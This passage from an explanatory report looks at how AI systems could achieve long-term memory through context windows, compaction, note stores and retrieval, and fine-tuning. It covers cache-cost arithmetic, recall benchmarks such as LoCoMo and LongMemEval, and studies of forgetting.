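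A system with a notes file can fairly write the list down, because that is how its memory works. But warning it about the delayed recall makes the task much easier, since it no longer has to judge whether the words are worth saving. *Release of cognitive and multimodal MRI data* describes the standard Rey procedure, in which participants don't know about the delayed recall in advance. Evaluators should test a system both with and without a warning. Both versions show whether it can save and find a list, but only the version without a warning shows whether it recognises what might matter later. If the software automatically saves every conversation in full, the warning should make little difference.

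### Word lists that stay in the context window

Researchers have run several classic memory experiments on language models, leaving the material in the context window throughout. An early example, now mainly of historical interest, is *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023). It measured how accurately GPT-J and models from the Pythia family, all small by today's standards, recalled facts from each position in a list. Like people, GPT-J remembered the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. Its accuracy on the first two or three facts barely changed as the lists grew longer. On a list of 20 facts, Pythia models of all the sizes compared recalled early facts better than middle ones, but only some also recalled late facts better.

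Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on seven effects known from human memory. In one set of experiments, the models read sentences that each put a person in a place. They then answered yes-or-no questions about every sentence, mixed with questions about an equal number of false pairings of the same people and places. If the sentences put a lawyer in a park and a doctor in a church, a false pairing might put the lawyer in the church.

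The researchers also varied how many sentences mentioned the same person or place, from 1 to 20. In people, such overlaps make each fact slower to retrieve. The models went on recognising nearly all the true sentences, but they accepted more and more of the false ones. To see this happening, the researchers used the probabilities that a model gave to "old" and "new" as answers to a question q:

a(q) = log [P(old | q) / P(new | q)]

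A positive value means that the model leans towards "old". As the overlaps increased, the value for false pairings of two familiar items rose from negative to positive. The model could still find the true sentences, but it also began to lean towards "old" for these false pairings.

Like people, the models accepted words that were related to the list but not on it. People who study "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", for example, often remember seeing "sleep". The models did better than people on nonsense words. People also remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, but the models didn't at the lengths tested. This differs from the 2023 result, but it doesn't prove that newer models have lost the effect, because the later experiments tested recognition, where the effect is usually weaker in people too.

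Hendrycks and colleagues count recall within a session as working memory, so these experiments don't measure storage. But they show that an evaluator can't rely on the number of correct answers, because a model can recognise every word on a list and still accept words that weren't on it. The recognition stage therefore needs tempting wrong answers, such as words closely related to the listed ones and words from the other lists.

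### One list, three versions of the same system

Suppose an evaluator draws 15 nouns at random and presents them five times to one model, without mentioning a later test. The model then reads a second list and a long stretch of unrelated text. After that, the evaluator asks for the first list in three different ways:

- **Weights alone:** a new session with an empty context window and no saved notes.
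- **Context kept:** the same session, with everything still in the window.
- **Notes file:** a new session, but with access to any notes that the system made in the first one.

The model scores below are predictions based on how each version works, not measurements. The human scores are the Spanish averages.

| | Person | Weights alone | Context kept | Notes file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 6.3 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
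| Fifth reading | 12.7 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Delayed recall | 11.4 | 0 | 15, or close to it | Usually 0 or 15 |
| Ability that delayed recall measures | Learning and retention | Storage in the weights | Working memory | Choosing, saving and finding information |

The first two rows are the same for all three versions because the list is always in the window during learning. The model scores 15 from the start, so the learning ratio is 0 / 0. Psychologists use the five readings to measure how quickly a person learns, but the readings provide no information about the model.

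With its weights alone, the model should recall nothing. It may say it has no record of a list, or it may invent one, and the count of intrusions distinguishes the two. In the recognition stage it can only guess. If it says yes to half of the 30 words, it will on average correctly accept 7.5 and falsely accept 7.5. An evaluator who counted only the correct acceptances might think it had remembered half the list.

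The version that keeps its context would easily pass the 90% threshold and do better than almost any person. The rule about starting a new session exists to exclude this result, which shows only that the model can find a list in a long text.

For the notes file, let s be the probability that the system saves the list, f the probability that it finds the note later, and c the share of the words that the note records correctly. The average score is then

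15 × s × f × c

If the system saves the 15-word list 60% of the time, finds the note 90% of the time and always copies the words correctly, it will recall an average of 8.1 words. Americans in their early seventies recalled a similar number, 8.3, after half an hour. But a person who scores 8 has forgotten some of the words, whereas the system would recall all 15 in 54% of runs and none in the other 46%. A single run could therefore suggest either perfect memory or none. Burnell and colleagues warn that repeated runs of the same task can give wildly different results, so the evaluator should report how often the system recalls the list as well as its average score.

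When the system fails, the evaluator can open the file and see whether the system never stored the list or stored it but failed to retrieve it. A psychologist testing a person has to infer this from the difference between recall and recognition.

A short list is an easy test for a system that takes notes. The evaluator could make it harder by scattering 15 facts through several days' worth of ordinary conversation and changing a few of them along the way. Neither the system nor a person with a notebook would know which facts to write down, and both would have to notice when an earlier note had become wrong. People would no longer all get full marks, so the evaluator could tell whether the system remembers better or worse than they do.

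## Whether a long context window can serve as long-term memory

If a context window could hold everything a worker reads in a year, a model might never need to store anything elsewhere. Amodei had something like this in mind when he imagined a window of 100 million words. Whether it would work depends partly on the window's cost and partly on how well a model can use that much text.

### How attention uses earlier text

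In each attention layer, a language model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The query represents the information to look for in the earlier text. The model compares queries with keys, and the value holds the information the token can contribute.

To process a new token, the model compares its query, q, with the key of each token so far. It turns the results into shares that add up to 1, then uses those shares to average the values. With kᵢ and vᵢ for the key and value of token i, and d for the length of each key, the calculation is

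shareᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

output = Σᵢ shareᵢ × vᵢ

Suppose a user writes that the deadline is now 15 March, and 200 pages later asks when the deadline is. The query from the question should match the keys near the earlier sentence, so the date gets a large weight in the average.

The model uses each token's query only once, but it uses the token's keys and values again for every later token. These don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recalculating them. Each layer usually has several sets of keys and values, called heads, which can respond to different things in the text.

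### What a million tokens cost

The size of the cache follows from the model's design:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. *Minima-KV* (2026) works this out for Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, each with 4 key-value heads of 256 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes:

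2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes

A million tokens would therefore need about 65.5 gigabytes (GB) for a single user, more than the 54 GB that the model's 27 billion weights take up at 2 bytes each. Older designs need far more. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates 328 GB for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, which would fill more than four of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Letting several queries share the same keys and values shrinks the cache, as does storing the keys and values in compressed form. Both methods reduce the memory needed per token, but the total still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

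Many newer models limit that growth by using full attention in only some of their layers. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), 27 of the 32 layers keep only the latest 128 tokens, which cuts storage from 128 to 20 kibibytes per token. In Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, 69 of the 93 layers store a table of numbers that stays the same size however long the text is. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that K3 needs about 26 GB for a million tokens, roughly a hundredth of what it would need with full attention in every layer, but this assumes values for some sizes that K3's developer hasn't published. A fixed-size table can't preserve every detail of a text that keeps growing, which is a good reason to keep some full-attention layers.

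*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that merges the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into single entries. In some layers, each new token attends to only the most relevant entries. Together with storing numbers at lower precision, this reduces the cache at a million tokens to about 2% of what a common design would need.

Long prompts are still expensive. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a price of $10 per million input tokens for the model, which was released in September 2026. According to alexcloudstar's *GPT-6 Astra Review*, the rate doubles for prompts above 272,000 tokens, so a question about a million tokens of material would cost about $20. Reusing a saved cache is much cheaper. IntuitionLabs gives Kimi K3's price as $3 per million tokens, or $0.30 if they are already cached. At the lower rate, asking 50 questions a day about the same million tokens would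 cost about $15 a day.

### How much text a job involves

Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read 120,000 words a day, or 27.6 million over 230 working days. A million tokens hold about 750,000 English words, so a year's reading would take up about 37 million tokens.

The leading developers all sell models with context windows of about a million tokens. IntuitionLabs lists 1.05 million for GPT-6 Astra. EconoTimes' *NEAR AI Catalog Entry Gives Claude Fable 5.2 a One-Million-Token Context Window* (2026) and AI Toolbox give similar figures for Anthropic's and Google's newest models. A few smaller or more specialised products have longer windows. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) announced a window of 4 million tokens on 2 December. Alibaba's Qwen-Long and Protea, a set of models from the South African company Refiant,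 both have 10-million-token windows. IT-Online reports that Protea is publicly available.

| Window | Examples | Eight-hour days of reading | Share of a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 | 6 | 3% |
| 4 million tokens | SubQ Savant | 25 | 11% |
| 10 million tokens | Qwen-Long, Protea | 63 | 27% |

Standard context windows have not been growing quickly. In 2024, Google gave all developers access to a 2-million-token window (*Gemini 1.5 Pro 2M context window, code execution capabilities, and Gemma 2*), twice the size its current models offer. Holding a year of one worker's reading would also take about 2.4 terabytes of cache at Qwen3.6-27B's rate per token, enough to fill the memory of 30 H100 chips.

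Hardly anyone reads for eight hours a day, so 37 million tokens is too high an estimate for many jobs. An assistant that only has to remember its conversations needs much less. If it exchanged 3,000 words a day with a user, a million-token window would last 250 days. But the estimate leaves out everything a worker sees and hears, and an AI agent can read files much faster than a person can, so a window of that size is too small for a year of office work.

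### What a model can learn within a session

Within those limits, a model can learn from its context as well as look things up in it. If a company calls its overdue invoices "red letters" and always lists them by region, the model usually needs only a few examples to use the term and the format correctly. The examples change the keys and values that later tokens attend to, but the weights stay the same.

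This kind of learning can go well beyond copying a format. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, a system has to discover how each one works by acting in it. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used no more actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

The result depended on what the software carried forward. Willison notes that OpenAI's setup preserved the model's reasoning between requests and used compaction for long conversations. The same model, with identical weights, scored 62.7% on the benchmark's default setup, so much of its apparent ability to learn came from access to its own earlier work.

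In a new session, the model would start again from nothing unless something put the old material back into the window.

### Finding one fact and combining many

A long context window is useful only if the model can use the text in it. In the simplest test, the model has to answer a question about one sentence hidden in a long text. Chroma, a company that sells a search database, points out that this usually tests whether a model can match words in the question with the same words in the text. Chroma also found that models performed worse as the input got longer, even on deliberately simple tasks, a problem often called context rot.

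OpenAI's MRCR is a harder retrieval test. A long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.4's scores declined beyond 256,000 tokens. Models have improved quickly since then. With eight similar requests and 512,000 to a million tokens of text, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%.

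Many questions at work require more than one fact. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) gives an example: to answer how many contracts expire this quarter, a model has to find every contract, check its date and keep count. On such questions, Qwen3-Next-80B's accuracy fell from 92.6% at 32,000 tokens to 59.6% at 200,000. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that accuracy at combining information fell faster than the paper's other measures in every model tested.

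A simple calculation shows why. If a model finds each fact with probability p, and an answer needs n facts, its chance of finding them all is

pⁿ

when the errors are independent. At 96.3% per fact, the chance of finding 20 facts is only 47%. Real errors aren't fully independent, and a model can check its work, but a small weakness in finding facts can still become a large one in combining them.

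The most useful comparisons test one model on both kinds of task at the same length:

| Model | Tokens | Finding | Combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16,000 | 100 | About 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 million | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 million | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 million | 97.5 | 79.4 |

The Qwen3-8B scores come from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), which tested this small model on retrieving a fact from a fixed position and on following a variable through six changes. There were only 30 trials at each length, but the difference is too large to be chance. The next three rows are from DeepSeek's report, which measured finding with MRCR and combining with CorpusQA, a set of questions about large collections of documents. The gap is 21 to 23 points for all three models. Some of it may reflect differences between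 the two tests, which are scored differently.

The Mythos 5 scores avoid part of that problem because both come from GraphWalks, in which the text is a long list of links between points. One task is to find every point that links directly to a given one, which takes a single step. The other is to find points several links away, which requires using each result to look for the next. On this second task, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens but 79.4 at a million. Agentpedia takes both scores from Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026).

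Newer models may have narrowed the gap. OpenAI's announcement for GPT-6 Astra reports near-perfect recall on MRCR but no other long-context scores, so we can't tell how well the model would count the expiring contracts. In *SagaScale* (2026), which asks questions about whole novels, most models became less accurate as the books got longer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

### What compaction loses

When a session outgrows the window, most agent software compacts it. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes the usual steps. Once the remaining space falls below a threshold, the software asks the model to summarise its work so far. It then starts a new context containing

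summary of the old context + the most recent messages

and the agent carries on. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that developers trigger this well before the window is full, because accuracy declines as the text gets longer. It also explains why they don't just delete the oldest messages: a detail that looked incidental may turn out to matter later.

Summaries can fail for the same reason. OpenAI acknowledges that compaction can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. Such an omission led Claude Code to undo an improvement that Patel had worked out with it. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that summaries became less predictable in length and content as contexts grew, so users can't easily tell in advance which details will be lost. Agents then spend time and tokens rediscovering what the summaries left out.

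A summary can also add errors. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) proposes removing any entry based on the model's unsupported reasoning rather than on something it observed. Otherwise, a guess about why a program crashed could enter the summary as a fact, and the agent would no longer have the original evidence to check it against.

These losses accumulate because, as *RECAP* (2026) explains, each new summary includes the previous one. If a detail has probability r of surviving one compaction, its chance of surviving k of them is

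rᵏ

A year's reading would need at least 36 compactions with a million-token window. Even if a detail had a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, one from the first week would have only about a 2% chance of lasting to the end of the year. A good summary keeps important details more often than this, but only if the model can identify them.

How much this matters depends on the task. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) compacted the contexts of successful agents partway through their tasks, then tested whether they could still finish. When compaction happened later, results got worse for search but better for programming. One likely reason is that progress in programming remains in the code, while search findings may exist only in the context. OpenAI has begun to reduce its dependence on summaries. In its programming tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows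 for anything missing from the notes.

### How long a window can replace memory

For a few days of intensive work, a long context window does much of what people use long-term memory for. It holds stories, procedures and exact wording, and the best models can find almost any single fact in it. While everything fits, keeping the full record can work better than retrieving parts of it. In *AgentLongBench* (2026), full context beat the memory tools at most of the lengths tested.

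A standard context window could hold the material for most of Hendrycks and colleagues' storage tasks, since 48 hours of non-stop reading comes to about 960,000 tokens. A week of reading comes to 3.4 million tokens, which would need a window like Savant's. The model would still fail, because the tasks require it to recall the material in a new session.

That rule still applies when a provider saves a session and reopens it, because the saved cache is an external store and the disk preserves the information between sessions. DeepSeek's software already stores key-value caches on disk so that it can reuse them when another request begins with the same text.

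The window also does little to organise what it holds. When a deadline moves, both dates stay in the text, and the model has to work out which is current every time someone asks. Accuracy falls fastest on tasks that require combining information, such as inferring an editor's taste from many separate corrections. People do some of this work once, through consolidation, and keep the result. A model with frozen weights has to repeat it for each answer unless it writes down its conclusion.

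## Whether notes and retrieval can serve as long-term memory

An external store can hold years of text on disk, whereas a standard context window fills up after about six days of a worker's reading. The model reads only the few entries it needs, so size matters less than choosing what to save and finding it again at the right moment.

### From a message to a note and back

Suppose again that a user mentions on Monday that a deadline has moved to 15 March. Some products let the model decide during the conversation whether to save this, some decide in a separate process afterwards, and some save every message. The system then writes an entry, either in the user's words or as a short restatement such as "Deadline moved to 15 March". A good entry also includes the date of writing, because otherwise the system can't later tell which day "next Friday" refers to.

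Next, the software indexes the entry so that a search can find it. On Friday the user might ask, "When do I have to hand in the report?", which has hardly a word in common with the note. Many systems therefore use an embedding model, a neural network that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers called a vector. Its training has taught it to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The software compares the question's vector, q, with each entry's vector, e:

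similarity = (q · e) / (|q| |e|)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question's vector is (0.9, 0.1), the deadline note's is (0.8, 0.3), and that of a note about the user's vegetarian diet is (0.1, 0.9), the deadline note scores 0.97 and the diet note scores 0.22.

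The software ranks the entries and copies the top few into the context window with the question. The model then uses them like any other text.

### Four designs

Retrieval-augmented generation, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as a workaround, is the simplest design. The software cuts documents into chunks, stores them, and fetches those closest to the question. Chunk size affects accuracy. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, tested this on conversations of about 26,000 tokens. Fetching two chunks of 256 tokens gave 61% correct answers, while fetching two of 2,048 tokens gave 49%, despite supplying eight times as much of the conversation. One likely reason is that a long chunk covers several topics, so its vector doesn't closely match a question about any one of them.

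*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) uses an idea from operating systems, which run programs too big for a computer's main memory by moving data to and from the disk. MemGPT's context window holds fixed instructions, a small block of key facts that the model can edit, and a queue of recent messages. When the window is about 70% full, the software inserts a warning, and the model can save anything important to the block or to an archive. When the window is full, the software removes about half a window's worth of messages and leaves a summary. Unlike simple compaction, MemGPT also keeps every message in a searchable database, so the model can recover details the summary left out.

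Mem0, a commercial product, stores short facts. After each exchange, a language model reads the two newest messages, the ten before them and a running summary, then lists any facts worth keeping. For each new fact, the software finds the ten most similar stored facts. The model then adds the new fact, uses it to extend an old one, deletes an old one that the new fact contradicts, or does nothing. Another version stores people, places and things as points in a graph, connected by links such as "lives in". It marks outdated links as invalid instead of erasing them, so it can still answer questions about the past.

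*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents ACE, a system that stores advice on how to do a task. Each entry in its "playbook" contains a strategy, a concept or a common mistake, and a count of how often the entry helped or did harm. One component attempts a task, another identifies what went right or wrong, and a third turns the lessons into new entries. An agent can similarly keep skill files, each with instructions and code for one kind of job.

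In ACE, ordinary code adds new entries to the playbook, so no model has to rewrite the whole text. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the risk of such rewriting with an earlier system that rewrote all its notes at every step. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes.

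Going by their designs, the four systems would handle the moved deadline differently:

| Design | In the store after Monday | In the context window on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Document retrieval | Both the old and the new message | The closest chunks, which might contain only the old date |
| MemGPT | Both messages, plus the new date in the block of facts if the model put it there | The block of facts, and older messages if the model searches for them |
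| Mem0 | Only the new date, if the model noticed the conflict | The closest facts |
| ACE | Perhaps a rule, such as confirming dates before planning | The playbook |

### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

ChatGPT has moved from saving notes during a chat to running a background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, that reads many conversations and keeps an up-to-date account of the user. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes this account as a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel. After a user's trip to Singapore, the process can change "You're going" to "You went". OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* adds that ChatGPT may also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, and searches them only when that is likely to improve the answer.

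Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction with Claude, whose older memory was a summary of past chats that the software updated every 24 hours. Claude now saves individual topics during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Paying users can also ask Claude to search their old chats, which can bring back details it never saved as memories.

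Anthropic does offer a background process to developers who build agents. According to its documentation page *Dreams*, an agent's notes accumulate duplicates, contradictions and stale entries over many sessions. A "dream" reads the notes along with transcripts of up to 100 sessions. Over minutes or hours, it writes a new store that merges the duplicates and replaces old values with the latest ones. The original store is unchanged, so a developer can reject the new one. Both companies' processes only rewrite text and leave the model's weights alone, unlike the consolidation in human sleep that the name "dream" suggests.

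Google's Gemini can use past chats, the user's instructions and connected Google apps. Android Authority reports that an entire inbox or photo library is too big for Gemini's context window, so Google uses a method called context packing to pick out relevant details. If a user asks about tyres, Gemini can find the car's model in an email and the tyre size in a photo. In November 2026, Google began rolling out a page where users can see and edit what Gemini remembers (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*).

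### What the recall benchmarks measure

Researchers often test these systems on LoCoMo, a 2024 benchmark of conversations that each run over many sessions. Two AI agents with invented personalities and life events produced the conversations, and people checked them for consistency (*RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory*, 2026). *AMA* (2026) evaluates systems on 1,540 questions about ten conversations: 841 that need one fact, 282 that combine several, 321 about time, and 96 that also need general knowledge.

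The full LoCoMo benchmark has 1,986 questions, according to *LycheeMemory V2* (2026). Most researchers leave out 446 of these, which *RecMem* (2026) describes as trick questions with false premises. Chhikara and colleagues left them out because the questions had no reference answers. The usual LoCoMo score therefore doesn't show whether a system invents memories, which psychologists check by counting intrusions.

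*LongMemEval* (2024) tests whether a system declines to answer when it should, and whether it can find facts, combine information from different sessions, reason about time and notice when a fact has changed. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) uses the common version of this benchmark, which has about 500 questions, each with its own chat history of around 115,000 tokens.

Chhikara and colleagues' LoCoMo results include the most important comparison, which is giving the model the whole conversation. GPT-4o-mini, a small model by today's standards, wrote the answers, and another model judged whether they were correct.

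| Method | Correct answers | Tokens supplied per question | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 72.9% | 26,031 | 9.9 seconds |
| Mem0, graph version | 68.4% | 3,616 | 1.1 seconds |
| Mem0 | 66.9% | 1,764 | 0.7 seconds |
| Zep, a competing product | 66.0% | 3,911 | 1.3 seconds |
| Best chunk retrieval | 61.0% | Up to 512 | 0.8 seconds |
| ChatGPT's memories | 52.9% | 4,437 | 0.5 seconds |

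The company that sells Mem0 ran this test, yet the full text still scored higher than both versions of its product. Mem0's advantage was that it supplied 93% less text and answered much faster. ChatGPT's low score partly reflects how the researchers used it. They pasted whole conversations into a chat and asked it to create memories. Most of those memories lacked dates, and ChatGPT answered only 22% of the questions about time correctly.

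The paper's breakdown by type of question also seems to contain a mistake. Weighting Mem0's four category scores by the number of questions in each gives a total of 62.1%, but the paper reports 66.9%. The same calculation exactly reproduces the published totals for Mem0, its graph version and Zep if the paper mixed up three of its labels and its "open domain" column covers the 841 single-fact questions. In that case, Zep beat Mem0 by 76.6% to 72.9% on the simplest and most common type of question.

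Other sellers' comparisons need similar care. *Memanto* (2026), a paper about a rival product, rates that product as meeting all six requirements on the paper's own list. It faults Mem0 for lacking conflict detection, although Chhikara and colleagues describe a step that deletes contradicted facts.

In Packer and colleagues' test, GPT-4 answered 92.5% of questions about five earlier chats correctly when it could search the original messages with MemGPT, and 32.1% without MemGPT, when it had only a summary of the chats. But the full chats would have fit in GPT-4's window of 8,192 tokens. Each had about a dozen messages, so at the paper's estimate of 50 tokens per message, all five came to about 3,000 tokens. The test showed that searching the messages works better than reading a summary of them, but it didn't compare searching with reading the full chats.

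The two main benchmarks, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, are now too short to show whether a store is necessary. A million-token context window could hold 38 LoCoMo conversations, by Chhikara and colleagues' estimate of their length, and a LongMemEval history would fill only 12% of the window. A store becomes essential for a history too long to read in full, such as a year of someone's work.

More recent studies have improved the design in some ways. In *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence*, from October 2026, two of the systems compared use the same saved memories, so any difference in their results must come from how they use those memories. However, Claude Opus 4.5 writes the memories, produces some of the answers and judges all of them, so it could miss the same errors in each role.

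The most recent figures for a widely used product come from OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, the original 2024 memory scored 41.5% for recalling facts and 31.4% for following preferences. The 2026 system scored about twice as high on both, but it still failed to follow a preference in nearly three cases out of ten.

### How stores fail

A passing remark that later matters may not have been saved, and some omissions are deliberate. By default, Claude doesn't save information about health, so it could suggest a wheat-based recipe to someone who mentioned a gluten allergy last week. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as an example of what Claude can remember if the user changes this setting. Keeping full transcripts makes such losses less likely but leaves much more text to search.

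Old entries can also remain in the store after the facts change. Mem0 replaces 1 March with 15 March only if the old date is among the ten entries its search returns and the model recognises the conflict. Otherwise both dates stay in the store, and a later search may return either. Some facts go out of date without any new message. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has returned home to California asks for takeaway food and gets suggestions for Singapore. Nobody had told ChatGPT that the trip was over, so it needed to work that out from the date.

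Similarity search can also miss an entry that matters. Suppose a store contains "Maya's wedding is on 12 June", and the user asks for flights to a conference in Tokyo from 10 to 14 June. The wedding is a good reason not to book, but the note doesn't closely resemble a question about flights. *LongMemEval* found that searches improved when the software indexed passages by the facts in them and took account of dates in the question. A search for everything in mid-June would find the wedding, but the system would first have to determine that it should check for other plans.

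Skills are the hardest kind of memory to keep in notes. A playbook works well when a person could state the lesson in a sentence. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that agents at Harvey, a legal software company, completed about six times as many tasks once they could use dreaming to remember workarounds for certain file types and tools. The result comes from Harvey's own test, and a sixfold rise means the agents had completed at most about 17% of the tasks before. Still, a few written tips could plausibly have made a big difference, because a workaround for a file type is easy to describe.

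An editor's taste is much harder to write down, so the model has to learn it from saved corrections. *MemoryBench* (2025) tests something similar by having a language model play users who give feedback, then measuring whether the system's work improves. The memory systems it tested made poor use of the feedback. This suggests that systems can store feedback without learning much from it, though the paper acknowledges that simulated users may behave differently from real ones.

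### Seeing, correcting and deleting memories

The main advantage of a memory store over weights is that people can read it. Claude's memories are short files, so a user can correct a company's old name in one of them, and the correction applies to every later conversation. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes more controls for developers, who can check a log to see which agent and session produced each memory, restore an earlier version, or remove text from the history.

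Deleting a memory is more complicated, because the same fact may be stored in several places. To remove something from ChatGPT completely, a user may have to delete the saved memory, the original chat, and any copies in files or connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" leaves the source in place. Deleting a chat with Claude doesn't delete the memories Claude made from it. Google tells Gemini users to both delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app that holds the information, since Gemini could find it again in either one.

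Automatic memory also makes it harder to inspect what is stored. OpenAI warns that its memory summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use, and that the sources listed under an answer may be incomplete. In the forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user complains that the change disrupted a list of explicit memories they had used as settings for ChatGPT. The summary captures more than the old list, which missed anything the user didn't think to save, but users can no longer check as easily what ChatGPT has stored.

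Keeping facts and stated preferences in readable notes is usually worth the drawbacks, and even an imperfect summary is far easier to correct than a set of weights. Readable notes help much less with a skill that nobody has managed to write down, because the notes contain no entry to correct.

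## Whether fine-tuning can add knowledge without erasing it

A developer can try to train a lesson into the model when nobody can write it down in a note. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, changes the weights, so its effects persist when a new session starts with an empty context window. Adding a lesson this way is difficult because the same weights also hold everything else the model can do.

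### Why learning one fact disturbs others

A training step on new material A changes the weights by −η∇L_A. If the step is small, the model's error on some older material B changes by approximately

ΔL_B ≈ −η (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

The product in brackets is positive when A and B call for similar changes to the weights, so learning A also improves B. When they call for opposite changes, the product is negative and B gets worse. For example, if a model had only two weights, with ∇L_A = (2, 1) and ∇L_B = (−1, 1), the product would be −1, and a step with η = 0.1 would raise the error on B by about 0.1. The harm from one step is small, but it can add up over the thousands of steps that fine-tuning can take.

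Forgetting also depends on how much unused capacity a model has. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Forgetting in Language Models* that a model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight. They nearly filled a model of only 6 million weights by training it on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per weight. It could then improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, as long as the training penalised changes to its old predictions. This is awkward for developers, who often train small models for a very long time because such models are cheap to run.

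### LoRA adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small added set. To a table of weights W, it adds the product of two much thinner tables, B and A:

W′ = W + (α / r) BA

The rank r is the width of the thin tables, and α controls how much they change W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With r = 16, B and A together contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. A developer can merge this adapter into W or keep it in a separate file. Switching off a separate adapter restores the original model exactly. Karpathy's idea of changing only a small set of weights for each user could work this way.

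Training fewer numbers doesn't guarantee less forgetting, because BA can change what W does with old inputs as well as new ones. Studies comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning conflict. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, cite a 2024 study in which LoRA forgot less but also learned less. When Marek and colleagues taught mathematics to a model with 205 million weights, LoRA learned less and forgot more. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, found that LoRA matched full training once the rank was high enough. LoRA's dependable advantage is that it needs less computer memory.

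### Repeating a fact and using it

A model may be able to repeat a new fact but not use it, or use it but lose older abilities, so an evaluator has to test all three. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) does so with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion weights. One of its invented facts is that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. A model can say what happens to Zorvathine below that temperature by repeating the fact, but to say whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, it has to use the fact together with what it knows about liquid nitrogen.

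The researchers first trained models on a single sentence in two fixed formats. The models often stated the fact without answering the question. Lenient grading, which gave credit for mentioning the fact, produced scores 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict grading, which required the right conclusion. Training on 24 varied examples, such as rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences, reduced the gap to 3 or 4 points. Training on the repeated sentence for eight times as many steps did not consistently improve results on the harder questions, so variety mattered more than repetition. *MixSD* (2026) similarly reports that fine-tuning often needs many versions of a fact and still struggles to match document retrieval.

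O'Neill and colleagues then taught a model twenty facts one after another. After the twentieth, its strict accuracy on the first nineteen was 1% when it had trained on repeated sentences and 46% when it had trained on varied examples. On a second set of facts, the accuracies were 3% and 37%.

How the researchers taught the later facts mattered much more than how they taught the original one. A fact taught with varied examples ended at 8% after ten more were taught through repetition, while a fact taught through repetition ended at 48% after ten more were taught with varied examples. Developers therefore can't protect a fact just by teaching it well, because a later update that relies on repetition can still make it hard to recall. The researchers acknowledge that this may be because repeating a sentence moves the weights further than the same number of steps on varied examples.

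Even with the better method, the model got worse at things it could already do. Its score on 100 questions testing mathematics, general knowledge and following a format fell from 81% to 62%, a very large loss for adding twenty facts. The model also became worse at using new facts supplied in its prompt, so some of the apparent forgetting may be general damage.

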